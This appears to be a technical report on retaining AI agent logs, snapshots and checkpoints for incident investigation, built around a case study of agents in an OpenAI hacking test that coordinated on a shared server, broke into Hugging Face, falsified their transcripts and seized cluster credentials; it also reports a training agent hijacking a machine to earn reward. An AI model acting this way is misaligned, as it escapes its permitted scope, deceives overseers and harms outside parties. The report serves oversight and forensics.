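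To find the cause, investigators would ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address its source. For this, METR wants them to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the environments, interview staff, and use classifiers to measure how often similar incidents occurred in the training data. For the most thorough investigations, it recommends ablations, in which researchers remove part of the training data and measure the effect. An ablation that starts from a stored checkpoint, called a branch run, takes far less compute than training again from the beginning.

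The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Finding an incident can add months more. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic discovered an incident from January that involved an unreleased early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. A developer should therefore keep the weights of any checkpoint that it lets act as an agent, even for a single evaluation.

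## Saving and restoring an agent's state

An agent's behaviour depends on its context, memory, files and tools as well as its model's weights. Engineers save much of this state so that an agent can resume after a crash or undo a mistake. Many agent frameworks call the saved state a checkpoint, but "snapshot" avoids confusion with model weights saved during training.

### The layers of an agent's state

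*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides an agent's state into working context, session history, persistent memory and environment. The table splits these further and adds the model and the agent's credentials.

| Layer | How to capture it | Rough size | Can an engineer restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and sampling settings | A hash of the weights, plus settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are | A few hundred bytes, plus one shared copy of the weights | Yes, if the developer kept the weights |
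| Context | A copy of the exact input to each model call | 400 KB for 100,000 tokens | Yes |
| Session history | A log of every message, tool call and result | Similar for text, far more with screenshots | Yes |
| Long-term memory | Every version of each entry | Small if it is text | Yes, if the old versions exist |
| Files | A file-system snapshot | Often megabytes after the first copy | Yes |
| Running processes | A process or virtual-machine snapshot | About 185 MB to more than 4 GB | Usually, on a compatible machine |
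| Credentials | The identifier and permissions, without the secret itself | A few bytes | It is safer to issue new ones |
| Inference server's cache | The cache's identifier, or a copy of the cache | Tens of gigabytes for a large model | Yes, by recomputing it from the context |
| Effects on outside systems | Each request and reply, checked against the other system's records | Small | No, though a further action can sometimes reverse them |

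To save computing time, the server caches intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token a model reads, so it doesn't have to process the whole text again to produce the next word. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers, each with 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, that is 126 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 516 KB per token. A context of 100,000 tokens takes about 52 GB in the cache but only 400 KB as text. An archive normally needs only the text and a record of which cache the server used.

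Unlike most evidence, credentials should be kept out of snapshots, because a stored copy may still work. The documentation for Crabbox, a tool for running programs on rented machines, warns that disk snapshots can contain credentials. With one provider, Cloudflare, users can't delete container snapshots, which expire 30 days after they are created or last restored. The documentation therefore advises replacing any secret that such a snapshot may have captured.

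### Four ways to save it

The method that uses the fewest resources is an append-only log, to which the harness adds entries without changing earlier ones. The log shows what happened, but an engineer can rebuild the agent's files and programs from it only by repeating the agent's actions. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of a system that copied the files back and then repeated the agent's earlier actions. A restore took 14.2 seconds, about half of which was spent repeating actions.

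Agent frameworks save conversation snapshots, which hold the messages, intermediate results and next steps. Inspect, testing software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can save an agent evaluation every few turns and automatically resume it when the user retries after a crash. In *DART* (2026), which tested agents on navigation and on filling in schedules, conversation snapshots took up only 12 to 15 KB.

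A file-system snapshot preserves files as they were at one moment. Many systems use copy-on-write, which leaves the old data in place and writes each change elsewhere, so a new snapshot uses space only for what changes. Process and virtual-machine snapshots also save the memory of running programs, such as a database server that the agent started.

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | What it misses |
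|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only log (Shah and Kathrotia) | 0.01 to 0.08 milliseconds per entry | Depends on how many actions an engineer must repeat | Files and processes, unless logged separately |
| Conversation snapshot (*DART*) | 13 to 34 milliseconds | Not reported separately | Most files and all processes |
| File-system snapshot (Btrfs or LVM, two Linux systems) | 10 to 100 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | Running processes |
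| Virtual-machine snapshot (E2B, a sandbox service) | 1.07 seconds | 0.42 seconds | Outside systems |
| Files and processes, changes only (DeltaBox) | 0.011 seconds | 0.002 seconds | Outside systems |

The last three rows come from Dong and colleagues, who built DeltaBox. It is fast because little changes between an agent's steps. In their tests, a step changed on average 12.2% of process memory and about 0.005% of the file system. Its two-millisecond restore also depends on keeping a frozen copy of the process in memory, which suits an agent trying several solutions. An archive would use the copy on disk, which took about nine milliseconds to restore.

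Simpler tools can be much slower. *RippleCP* (2026) saved coding agents' files and transcripts, but not their running processes, in compressed archives averaging 14 MB. Saving an archive took 4.4 seconds on average, and restoring it took 9.7 seconds.

### Which snapshots are good enough

In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how much state an agent needs to recover from a crash. They recorded agents completing 100 tasks from each of two benchmarks, replayed the recordings with one crash at a random point, and checked whether the result was still correct. On Terminal-Bench, whose tasks often depend on running programs, restoring only the conversation worked in 8% or 13% of runs, depending on the agent. Restoring the files as well raised this to 28% or 42%. On SWE-bench, where agents repair code, restoring the conversation and files was enough in every run.

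Their system, Crab, succeeded in every run on both benchmarks. It works as follows:

1. When the agent sends its next request to the model, Crab treats the previous turn as finished.
2. It checks which files and processes have changed since the last snapshot.
3. It saves only what has changed, while the agent waits for the model's reply.
4. If the reply arrives first, Crab holds it back until the snapshot is complete.

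Between 70% and 87% of turns needed no snapshot. Even with a crash in every task, the agents took at most 1.9% longer than without crashes or snapshots. Saving everything after every turn made one agent take up to 3.78 times as long when 96 sandboxes shared a machine.

Selective saving also makes an archive affordable. Terminal-Bench tasks took about 117 turns, and the smallest process snapshot would be about 185 MB. Saving one at every turn for a million tasks would take up about 22 PB, and storing that for five years would cost $1.3 million at the deep-archive price used earlier. Crab made process snapshots in 5% to 8% of turns. At that rate, storage would cost between $65,000 and $104,000.

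Crab saves what an agent needs to continue, but an investigator may need more. If an agent creates a file, sends it somewhere and deletes it within one turn, the snapshot at the end of that turn won't contain the file. The log therefore has to include the commands the agent runs and a copy of any file it sends out.

### What each log entry needs

Suppose an accounts agent pays a supplier's invoice for €4,800. The minimum useful log entry would look like this:

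| Field | Entry for the payment | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact time | 3 March 2026, 10:00:04.218 UTC | To match the entry with the bank's records |
| Agent identity | Accounts agent 7, session 1832, working for the finance department | To establish which agent acted and for whom |
| Model hash | Fingerprint of the weights, plus the sampling settings | To test the model that acted, rather than its successor |
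| Input | Hash of the full context and a link to the stored text | To see what the agent had in front of it |
| Action | Pay €4,800, reference 2291-A, under approval 566 | To see what it requested and on whose authority |
| Result | The bank's confirmation, or a note that no reply arrived | To separate an attempted payment from a completed one |
| Parent and sub-agents | The purchasing agent that assigned the task and the sub-agent that read the invoice | To follow a mistake back to the agent that made it |

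A company that rents a model usually can't compute a hash of its weights. It can log the exact version name and the provider's request number, but only the provider can link these to a set of weights.

The harness should write a log entry before it sends a payment and add the result afterwards. If the agent crashes in between, the unfinished entry shows that a payment may have gone out. The log also has to be stored where the agent can't edit it, since restoring an earlier state often removes later messages from the session history. Shah and Kathrotia include in each entry a hash of the previous one, which exposes later changes or deletions. Missing entries can matter as much as altered ones, as they did in the Hugging Face case, where the transcripts of OpenAI's agents had gaps.

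Shah and Kathrotia also record where each piece of text came from, how often the agent has used an approval, and which snapshot and server cache belong together. They tested these additions on 240 runs, after planting a fault in half of them. They could identify the step that caused the fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs using the full records, 48.3% when the links between pieces of text were removed, and 16.7% using only a log of tool calls. The full records would probably do less well in real incidents, because they were designed to catch the kinds of fault planted in the test.

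Their entries averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand entries takes up about half a megabyte. Storing a million such runs in deep archive for five years would cost about $31. These figures exclude the full text, which may contain personal data. Screenshots for a thousand steps take up hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes, and the harness can't retake them once the screen has changed.

### What agents forget

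A long task can produce more text than a model can read at once. The harness then uses compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a summary that leaves out details. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which compaction kept, on average, only 17% of the constraints that users had set.

Suppose the purchasing department had told the accounts agent that the order was cancelled, but compaction dropped the message an hour before the payment. An investigator who sees only the final context would conclude that nobody had told the agent. An investigator who also has the earlier context could see that the summary had lost the message. The company would need to fix the compaction program, since changing how staff report cancellations wouldn't help.

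Long-term memory can change in a similar way when consolidation merges old entries into fewer, shorter ones. A note that an intern thought a supplier had changed banks might become a plain statement that the supplier had changed banks. In tests cited by Shah and Kathrotia, 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system kept a claim during consolidation but lost its source's limits on how the agent could use it. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

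The agent should work from an up-to-date memory, while the log keeps the earlier versions of entries where the agent won't read them by mistake. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, agents that only added to their memory did worse than agents with no memory once earlier facts had reversed, but removing contradicted entries kept agents accurate.

The log should hold the full context before and after each compaction, and the instructions given to the model that wrote the summary. It should also hold every version of each memory entry, with links to the conversations the entry came from. Shah and Kathrotia would keep those conversations for at least as long as the resulting memory. The text takes up little space, so storage cost is a weak reason to discard it.

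Harnesses can also lose less information when they shorten the context. One method copies the user's constraints into a separate list before compaction and keeps that list in the context. Another replaces old tool results with placeholders that let the harness reload the originals. On a software repair benchmark, placeholders worked as well as summaries and cost less.

### Why restoring an agent does not undo its acts

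When an engineer restores the accounts agent to a moment before the payment, the bank still has the payment on record. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of restore in *ACRFence*, using a coding agent and simulated services, including a bank. When they restored the agent to a point before an irreversible action, it repeated the action in all ten trials, compared with none of the ten trials without a restore.

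Banks and other services often detect duplicates by ignoring a request that has the same reference number as an earlier one. This works when an ordinary program retries, because it sends the same request again. A language model writes the request again and may give it a different number. If it does, the service treats the request as a new payment. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't reliably prevent this, because rounding differences in graphics processors can still change the output. Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated actions or similar problems in 12 agent frameworks.

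A restored agent may also hold a one-time approval that it has already used but has no record of using. In two trials, a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again. A service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected it.

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a wider range of failures. They ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems, 1,735 runs in all, and restored each run from a randomly chosen snapshot. They counted only failures that could affect the task's result.

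| System | What it restores | Default limit on snapshots | Runs with missing state | Runs with mismatched state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results and next steps | None | 86% | 0% |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and memory | None; developers can set one | 95% | 0% |
| Hermes | Project files and the last conversation turn | 20 per project and 500 MB in total | 73% | 69% |
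| Cline | Project files, task history or both | None | 82% | 72% |
| E2B | The sandbox's files, memory and processes | None | 0% | 0% |

State is mismatched when the restored parts come from different moments. For example, an agent's memory might include a record that a file passed its tests, while the file has gone back to an untested version. E2B avoided both problems because it saves files and memory together.

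No system avoided every failure. In 68% of all runs, the restored agent repeated part of its work and got a different result that could affect the task. In 11%, something outside the snapshot had changed in a way that mattered. The restored agent forgot its earlier effects on outside systems in only 2% of runs, but few of the tasks involved such effects. The figures are also a poor basis for ranking the systems, because each system saved snapshots at different points.

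Saved text can also change meaning after a restore. Wu, Li and colleagues found 1,357 references in the agents' saved state whose meaning depended on when they were read, including 222 uses of "now". Agents should store actual dates and version numbers instead.

Changing the order of saving and acting doesn't solve the problem. In a separate test with 96 tasks, Wu, Li and colleagues interrupted agents between an outside action and the snapshot that recorded it. When the action came first, 90 restored agents handled the action wrongly, typically by repeating it. When the snapshot came first, 93 did, typically by skipping an action that never happened. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) proposes a machine-checked standard for what saving and resuming should guarantee, which could help developers find faults in a framework before they rely on it.

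#### Undoing an action with another action

Some outside changes are reversible. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that takes snapshots of local files and processes and records how to reverse changes made through supported services. Before the agent changes a database, for example, the system saves the original rows so that it can restore them. Using the system added 1% to 3% to the time taken by system-administration and database tasks.

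Reversing a change doesn't undo all of its effects. Someone may have read the altered record before it was restored, and recalling an email doesn't erase what the recipient has already read. The log should therefore keep both the original action and its reversal.

#### When the server's cache survives

A restore can also fail inside the model's server. If the application rejects what an agent has begun writing, it removes that text from the transcript. But a server that keeps its cache for the whole session may still hold results computed from the removed text.

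Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested this on seven open-weight models with 3.8 to 36 billion parameters. Each model had to choose the recipient of a sensitive document after the application had removed some earlier text from the model's input. In 25 of 63 cases, the leftover cache led the model to choose an unauthorised recipient. Rebuilding the cache from the remaining text prevented the error in all 63. Two models failed in all nine of their cases, and three failed in none.

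An investigator could easily mistake such a failure for chance, because running the saved transcript with a fresh cache would produce the correct recipient. The log should therefore record whether the server kept its cache after a rollback. The problem doesn't affect servers that reuse a cache only when its text exactly matches the current request. Commercial providers often don't show customers how their caches work, so Zhang and Yang treat those systems as unknown.

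### Restoring the agent that paid the invoice

Suppose the harness snapshots the accounts agent at 10:00:00, after a manager has approved a €4,800 payment. At 10:00:04, the agent sends the bank a payment request under reference 2291-A. The bank pays a second later, but the agent's machine crashes before the confirmation arrives. The harness restores the 10:00:00 snapshot, in which the payment is approved but not yet made. The agent writes a new request under a different reference, 2291-B, and the bank pays again.

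To continue the work safely, the harness should do the following:

1. Save the log and whatever remains of the crashed agent before restoring anything.
2. Restore the files, processes and conversation from the same moment, and rebuild the server's cache.
3. Find every outside request in the log that has no result, and ask the bank what happened to reference 2291-A.
4. If the bank has paid, give the agent the bank's confirmation. If the bank confirms that it has not paid and will not process the first request, send the request again with the same reference.
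5. If the answer is unclear, stop and ask a person.

Zhang and Liu (2026) support the last step in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*. They argue that even a complete snapshot can be the wrong place to continue from, so the system should decide separately whether the next action is allowed. An uncertain outside change can be enough reason to stop.

Crab also repeats a command that was unfinished when the sandbox crashed. Repeating a change to a local file is safe because the restore has removed any partial change. A payment command needs the extra check with the bank.

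Zheng and colleagues propose automating part of this check with ACRFence, which would log each irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model would compare any new request with the logged actions. If the request meant the same thing as a logged action, the agent would receive the recorded result. If it differed, ACRFence would block it until someone explicitly started a new branch of work. Zheng and colleagues have not built the system, and the second model could make mistakes.

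Suppose the company wants to know why the agent paid for a cancelled order. An engineer can restore the same snapshot as an isolated copy, with no working credentials and a simulated bank in place of the real one. The engineer would also keep the copy's new memories and log entries separate from those of the working agent.

*SecondChance* (2026), which tests how agents recover from errors, shows how to prepare such a copy. Before the model acts, the software compares file hashes, database values and earlier tool results with the originals. The researchers also generate new replies from a simulated user, because the original replies may not fit what the restored agent does next. If a command that relies on the network gives a different result, they treat any outcome that depends on the difference as unverified.

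The engineer could ask the copy why it made the payment, but its explanation might be wrong. Changing one part of the context gives better evidence. The engineer could run 50 copies with the summary that left out the cancellation and 50 with the original message put back. If 47 of the first group made the payment and only two of the second did, the omission would be the likely cause.

As with branch runs, a single pair would be weak evidence. *RippleCP* found that the difference between two versions of a run could reverse from one pair to the next. Software such as StateFork, described in DAPLab's *StateFork give agents a rewind button* (2026), can create these branches using different snapshot methods, and engineers don't have to rewrite the agent.

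## What investigators could and could not establish from retained records in 2026

Investigators used an AI developer's records to try to explain what hundreds of agents had done in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The records showed in detail what happened and contained good evidence of why agents joined in. The evidence of how training had produced the behaviour was weaker, and no researcher could run the main model to see what else it would do.

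### The incident

On 7 July, OpenAI restarted a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a target program through one particular flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of the 898 tasks may be impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of them remain unsolved by any model, despite many attempts.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some found they could leave messages for each other on a shared server that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored. They first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and the company shut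 them out on 13 July. About 95% of the agents ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI made the connection only after an alert on 19 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and in its own investigation it had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same storage account. The two companies so established the link by comparing their records.

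OpenAI had already seen part of the evidence on 27 June, when responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI had kept the evidence, but it says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the messages at the time.

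### What the outside investigators received

METR and Redwood Research sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices. The records they received grew with each visit.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated share of relevant agent activity |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later 285 | Not yet measured |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A bit over 90% |

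The investigators also had a copy of the message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, which they used to estimate how many transcripts were missing. They drew messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. On the second visit, 15 of the sampled messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the author of only three. OpenAI later found six and, in a larger check of its own, estimated coverage at roughly 30%.

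OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, it instead supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board. The researchers then traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that wrote them. They matched six more to an agent but not to an action, and could not match the last one at all. Based on this sample alone, the true share of messages traceable to an exact action could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

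The researchers could run this test because the server stored the messages separately from the transcripts. With the transcripts alone, they could not have estimated how much was missing.

The larger set of transcripts also led the researchers to correct earlier conclusions. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared often on the board, referred to a stage of a joint project, but it was usually the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. They also did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified some of their own records.

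If each of the 1,300 transcripts had ten million tokens, together they would take up about 52 GB, and storing them for five years would cost about $3 at the deep-archive price used earlier. Reading them cost far more. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

Most of those credits paid for GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. The researchers did not catch it lying but could not rule this out, and it also made ordinary mistakes. In one case, an attacking agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make the deception clear.

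Mistakes in searching the records matter most for claims that something did not happen. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. This is useful evidence, but a similar search for falsified records missed at least one known case, so more agents may have considered alerting someone.

### What was missing from the transcripts

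Some of the missing activity was lost when an agent's container, the isolated environment in which it ran, reset to an earlier state. The reset erased recent entries from the transcript and from the agent's own memory, but the messages it had posted stayed on the board. One agent later found messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased records of 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

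Other transcripts seem to end too early. In three cases, the researchers found a message that an agent had apparently posted half an hour to three and a half hours after its transcript stopped.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available. The researchers looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times of the actions in between. When they tested this method on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. But the worst estimate was about nine hours off, and the test mostly covered parts of transcripts where known times were close together.

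Errors of a few minutes make little difference to an account of a four-day attack, but they can change who appears to have discovered something first. At least three agents seem to have falsified a record shortly before the agent whose method spread on the board. Wijk and colleagues cannot tell whether the others ignored these earlier discoveries or the estimated times are wrong. An exact time on every log entry would have settled the order.

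The researchers also could not explain why the attack faded. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them. The answer may be in the logs of the system that started and stopped the agents, but the researchers had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure data and could only request data sets.

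### When agents alter their own records

The agents wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved the task, so many looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, or more than 7% of the set, contain entries that misrepresent what a command did or returned.

Every case of tampering the researchers found was a small, obvious test. They found no agent that had managed to rewrite earlier entries by 13 July, the end of the period they examined. The agents showed no sign of falsifying their written reasoning, which often described these tests openly, and this made it especially valuable as evidence. But more skilful tampering would be harder to detect, so the researchers couldn't rule it out.

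OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with 96 transcripts containing false entries. The graders and monitors may read a different log from the one the researchers received. Or the log may have accurately stored false output from the agent's computer, which would mislead readers even though nobody altered the log. OpenAI could resolve the question by comparing the 96 transcripts with the logs that its monitors read.

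Hashing each log entry would not have prevented this problem, because these entries were already false when the harness wrote them. To detect false entries, a developer needs a second record of the agent's actions, made on a machine the agent cannot reach.

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the server. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never succeed, and they think it unlikely that the copy was materially altered. They could have checked this if OpenAI had stored a daily hash of the board outside the server.

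### What stored rollouts showed about training

OpenAI could look further back than the outside researchers because it had kept rollouts from the research model's training runs. Its staff reviewed millions of rollouts from training and evaluation with classifiers they had improved after learning what to look for.

Investigators found that agents had increasingly probed and exploited computer systems outside their tasks during one training run. One task required an agent to publish a post on a test website with a specific update time, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent gained control of the underlying machine, changed the time there and received a positive reward.

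The review also found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during training, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that other agents were not supposed to have, rose sharply. A count of incidents alone would have missed this rise, so it helps to record how serious each case is.

OpenAI's published graph of the rise in probing covers only "some part of training" for one run, according to its caption. OpenAI does not identify that part or say what happened before or after it. The accompanying text does not give the rate of probing or the number of rollouts behind the graph. Readers can tell that probing increased for a time, but not when it began or whether it later levelled off.

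The rewarded examples and the rising rate together make reinforcement a plausible cause. But other things change during training, including the model's general ability to find weaknesses in software. Resuming training from an earlier snapshot with the faulty tasks removed could separate these explanations, but OpenAI does not report doing this.

OpenAI also used stored rollouts to test new safeguards. It ran its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, on some of the rollouts from the attack. In these preliminary tests, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These are the company's own results, and an outsider would need the same rollouts to check them.

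### What happened to the checkpoints

By 23 July, OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work on the family of research models and locked down their weights. Two days later, it stopped training and using the model behind the attack and all models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down another, little-used checkpoint from the same family. OpenAI then moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

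Finding another checkpoint six days after the lockdown suggests that OpenAI did not have a complete list of the family's checkpoints and where they were in use. If a dangerous model's checkpoint is missing from such a list, someone could keep using it after a lockdown, or an automatic deletion program could remove it before auditors could examine it.

Moving the checkpoints and removing the other copies makes theft or misuse harder and doesn't have to damage the evidence. But an investigator would want a hash of each file from before the move and a record of who moved it. OpenAI has not said in its report whether it made these records, whether the checkpoints include the optimizer state needed for a branch run, or how long it will keep them.

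The outside researchers could not run the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. They therefore could not test whether an agent would still have joined the attack if its task had been solvable, or if nobody else had been on the board. The weights still exist, so OpenAI could allow such tests later in an isolated environment.

### Containing an attack without destroying evidence

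Responders had good reasons to act quickly, because on 19 July agents took control of part of OpenAI's computing cluster and read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. Over the next day or so, OpenAI ended six programs the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas agents had used to exchange messages. It also wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew to be compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster.

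Wiping a machine removes whatever an attacker left behind, but it also destroys files, running programs and local logs that an investigator may need. OpenAI says it preserved the files the agents had stored with the outside service. It does not say whether it copied the compromised machines before wiping them.

Accounts differ on what survived the earlier clean-up of the package server. OpenAI says it took the server offline on 5 July and preserved its storage. Wijk and colleagues report OpenAI's assurance that the switch to a new server on 6 July erased all messages on the old board. Both could be true if the new server started empty and OpenAI kept a copy of the old one. OpenAI's detailed timeline of events on the old server supports this reading. But the outside researchers saw only one transcript from before the switch and no messages from the ten days leading up to it.

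A developer can often contain an attack and preserve evidence by disconnecting the machine from the network, taking a snapshot from outside the machine, and then wiping the machine. A virtual-machine snapshot took about a second in the tests described earlier. The snapshot has to stay isolated because it may contain stolen credentials or a working attack program.

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had stopped a week before the alert, so snapshots taken in response to it would probably have come too late. The harness would have needed to save a snapshot automatically as each agent finished. At 4 GB each, snapshots for all 1,200 agents on the board would take up 4.8 TB and cost less than $300 to store for five years.

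OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym and removed the package server from the agents' environment. This was sensible, but reproducing the incident now requires a saved copy of the test, the harness and the server software with its flaws intact. The model's weights alone would not be enough to recreate the conditions in which the agents found each other.

### The terms of outside access

The researchers spent six days on site. Their agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, but nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident and its planned fixes. It also left out some of the questions in METR's own framework for such investigations, including how the behaviour had arisen in training.

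Because of these limits, outsiders examined only the middle of the episode. The public has to rely on OpenAI's account of the first improvised message boards in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. Their private version contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 word for word. They paraphrased some of the others. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Readers have to trust them on this, but they could publish the terms of their access, which is some reassurance.

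The researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and were not asked to check it. The two accounts sometimes disagree. Both describe an agent finding Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July, but Wijk and colleagues say it found two that worked, while OpenAI counts 14. They may have counted differently. Someone with access to the original transcript could probably resolve the discrepancy in minutes.

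Critics objected to how much control OpenAI had. The Indian Express wrote in a headline that the watchdogs "were kept on a short leash". Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in their report that they worried a harsh account might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They still stand by their conclusions and consider the investigation a strong precedent, partly because OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data.

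The extra visits improved the findings. But the researchers first proposed a broader set of records on 3 August, and OpenAI initially kept to the existing ones because assembling more would take substantial time. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the public account would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity.

### What deletion after 30 days would have hidden

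Suppose OpenAI had deleted every transcript and server record after 30 days. The table shows when the evidence of each event would have disappeared.

| Event | Date | Deletion date | Available at the alert on 19 July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known file that agents wrote to the package server | 20 April | 20 May | No |
| First message on the original board | 12 May | 11 June | No |
| First internet access through the server | 26 May | 25 June | No |
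| First administrator access to the server | 26 June | 26 July | Yes |
| Agents run commands inside Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 10–12 August | Yes |

If OpenAI had stopped deleting records on 20 July, when it connected its agents to the attack, the records of the attack would have survived, and investigators could still have worked out what the agents did at Hugging Face. But they would have lost the evidence that agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and might have concluded that the messaging first appeared in the ExploitGym tests. Even if OpenAI had stopped deleting records at the first security alert on 27 June, the messages from 12 May would already have been gone.

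If nobody had stopped deletion, the transcripts of the attack would have disappeared by 12 August. The outside researchers received the larger set of transcripts on 15 August.

A 30-day limit would have hampered the review of training even more. On the final day of a 100-day run, only the last 30 days of rollouts would remain. If probing had risen during the first two months and then levelled off, the surviving rollouts would show a constant rate, and staff could easily conclude that training had not changed it.

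Incidents can go unnoticed for much longer, as they did at Anthropic. In July 2026, the company reviewed old transcripts and found incidents from April. It didn't find the January incident described earlier until August. A 30-day retention rule would have deleted the January transcripts by early March and the April ones by the end of May. A 90-day rule might have saved some of the April transcripts, but it would have deleted the last of the January ones by the start of May.

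After the Hugging Face attack, 15 attorneys general demanded that evidence be preserved. Such a demand can stop future deletion, but it cannot recover records that a company has already deleted on its ordinary schedule.

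## Laws and company promises that require records to be kept

AI laws in Europe and the United States mostly require companies to keep documents about a model. The EU will also require some companies to keep logs of AI systems in use. A company usually has no legal duty to keep training checkpoints and rollouts until a regulator orders it to or a lawsuit or investigation is likely, and by then it may have deleted them.

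### Logs of systems in use

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for high-risk AI systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems used as safety components of certain regulated products, such as lifts. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Act as amended in July 2026.

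Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those systems must log when each use started and ended, which database they searched, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result.

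For other systems, the Act leaves what the logs contain largely to the company and technical standards. It doesn't mention an agent's context, reasoning or memory. A company whose agent ranks job applicants might therefore comply by logging only times, actions and results, which would not show that a hidden instruction in a CV had changed the ranking. The accounts agent in the earlier example would probably not count as high-risk, because paying invoices is not on the Act's list.

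Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control. Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, which uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep them with the records that financial law already requires. Under Article 21, authorities can demand the provider's logs if they give reasons.

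The words "under its control" matter for agents that run on a rented model. Under a zero data retention contract, the model's supplier does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. The only copy may then be the one the customer's harness saves, and if the harness doesn't save one, nobody can recover the prompts and outputs.

An incident can also take longer than six months to notice. If Anthropic had kept logs for exactly six months, it would have deleted the logs of its January 2026 incident by the end of July, before it discovered the incident.

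None of these log duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It moves the high-risk deadlines to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this delay as the first change to prepare for. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities.

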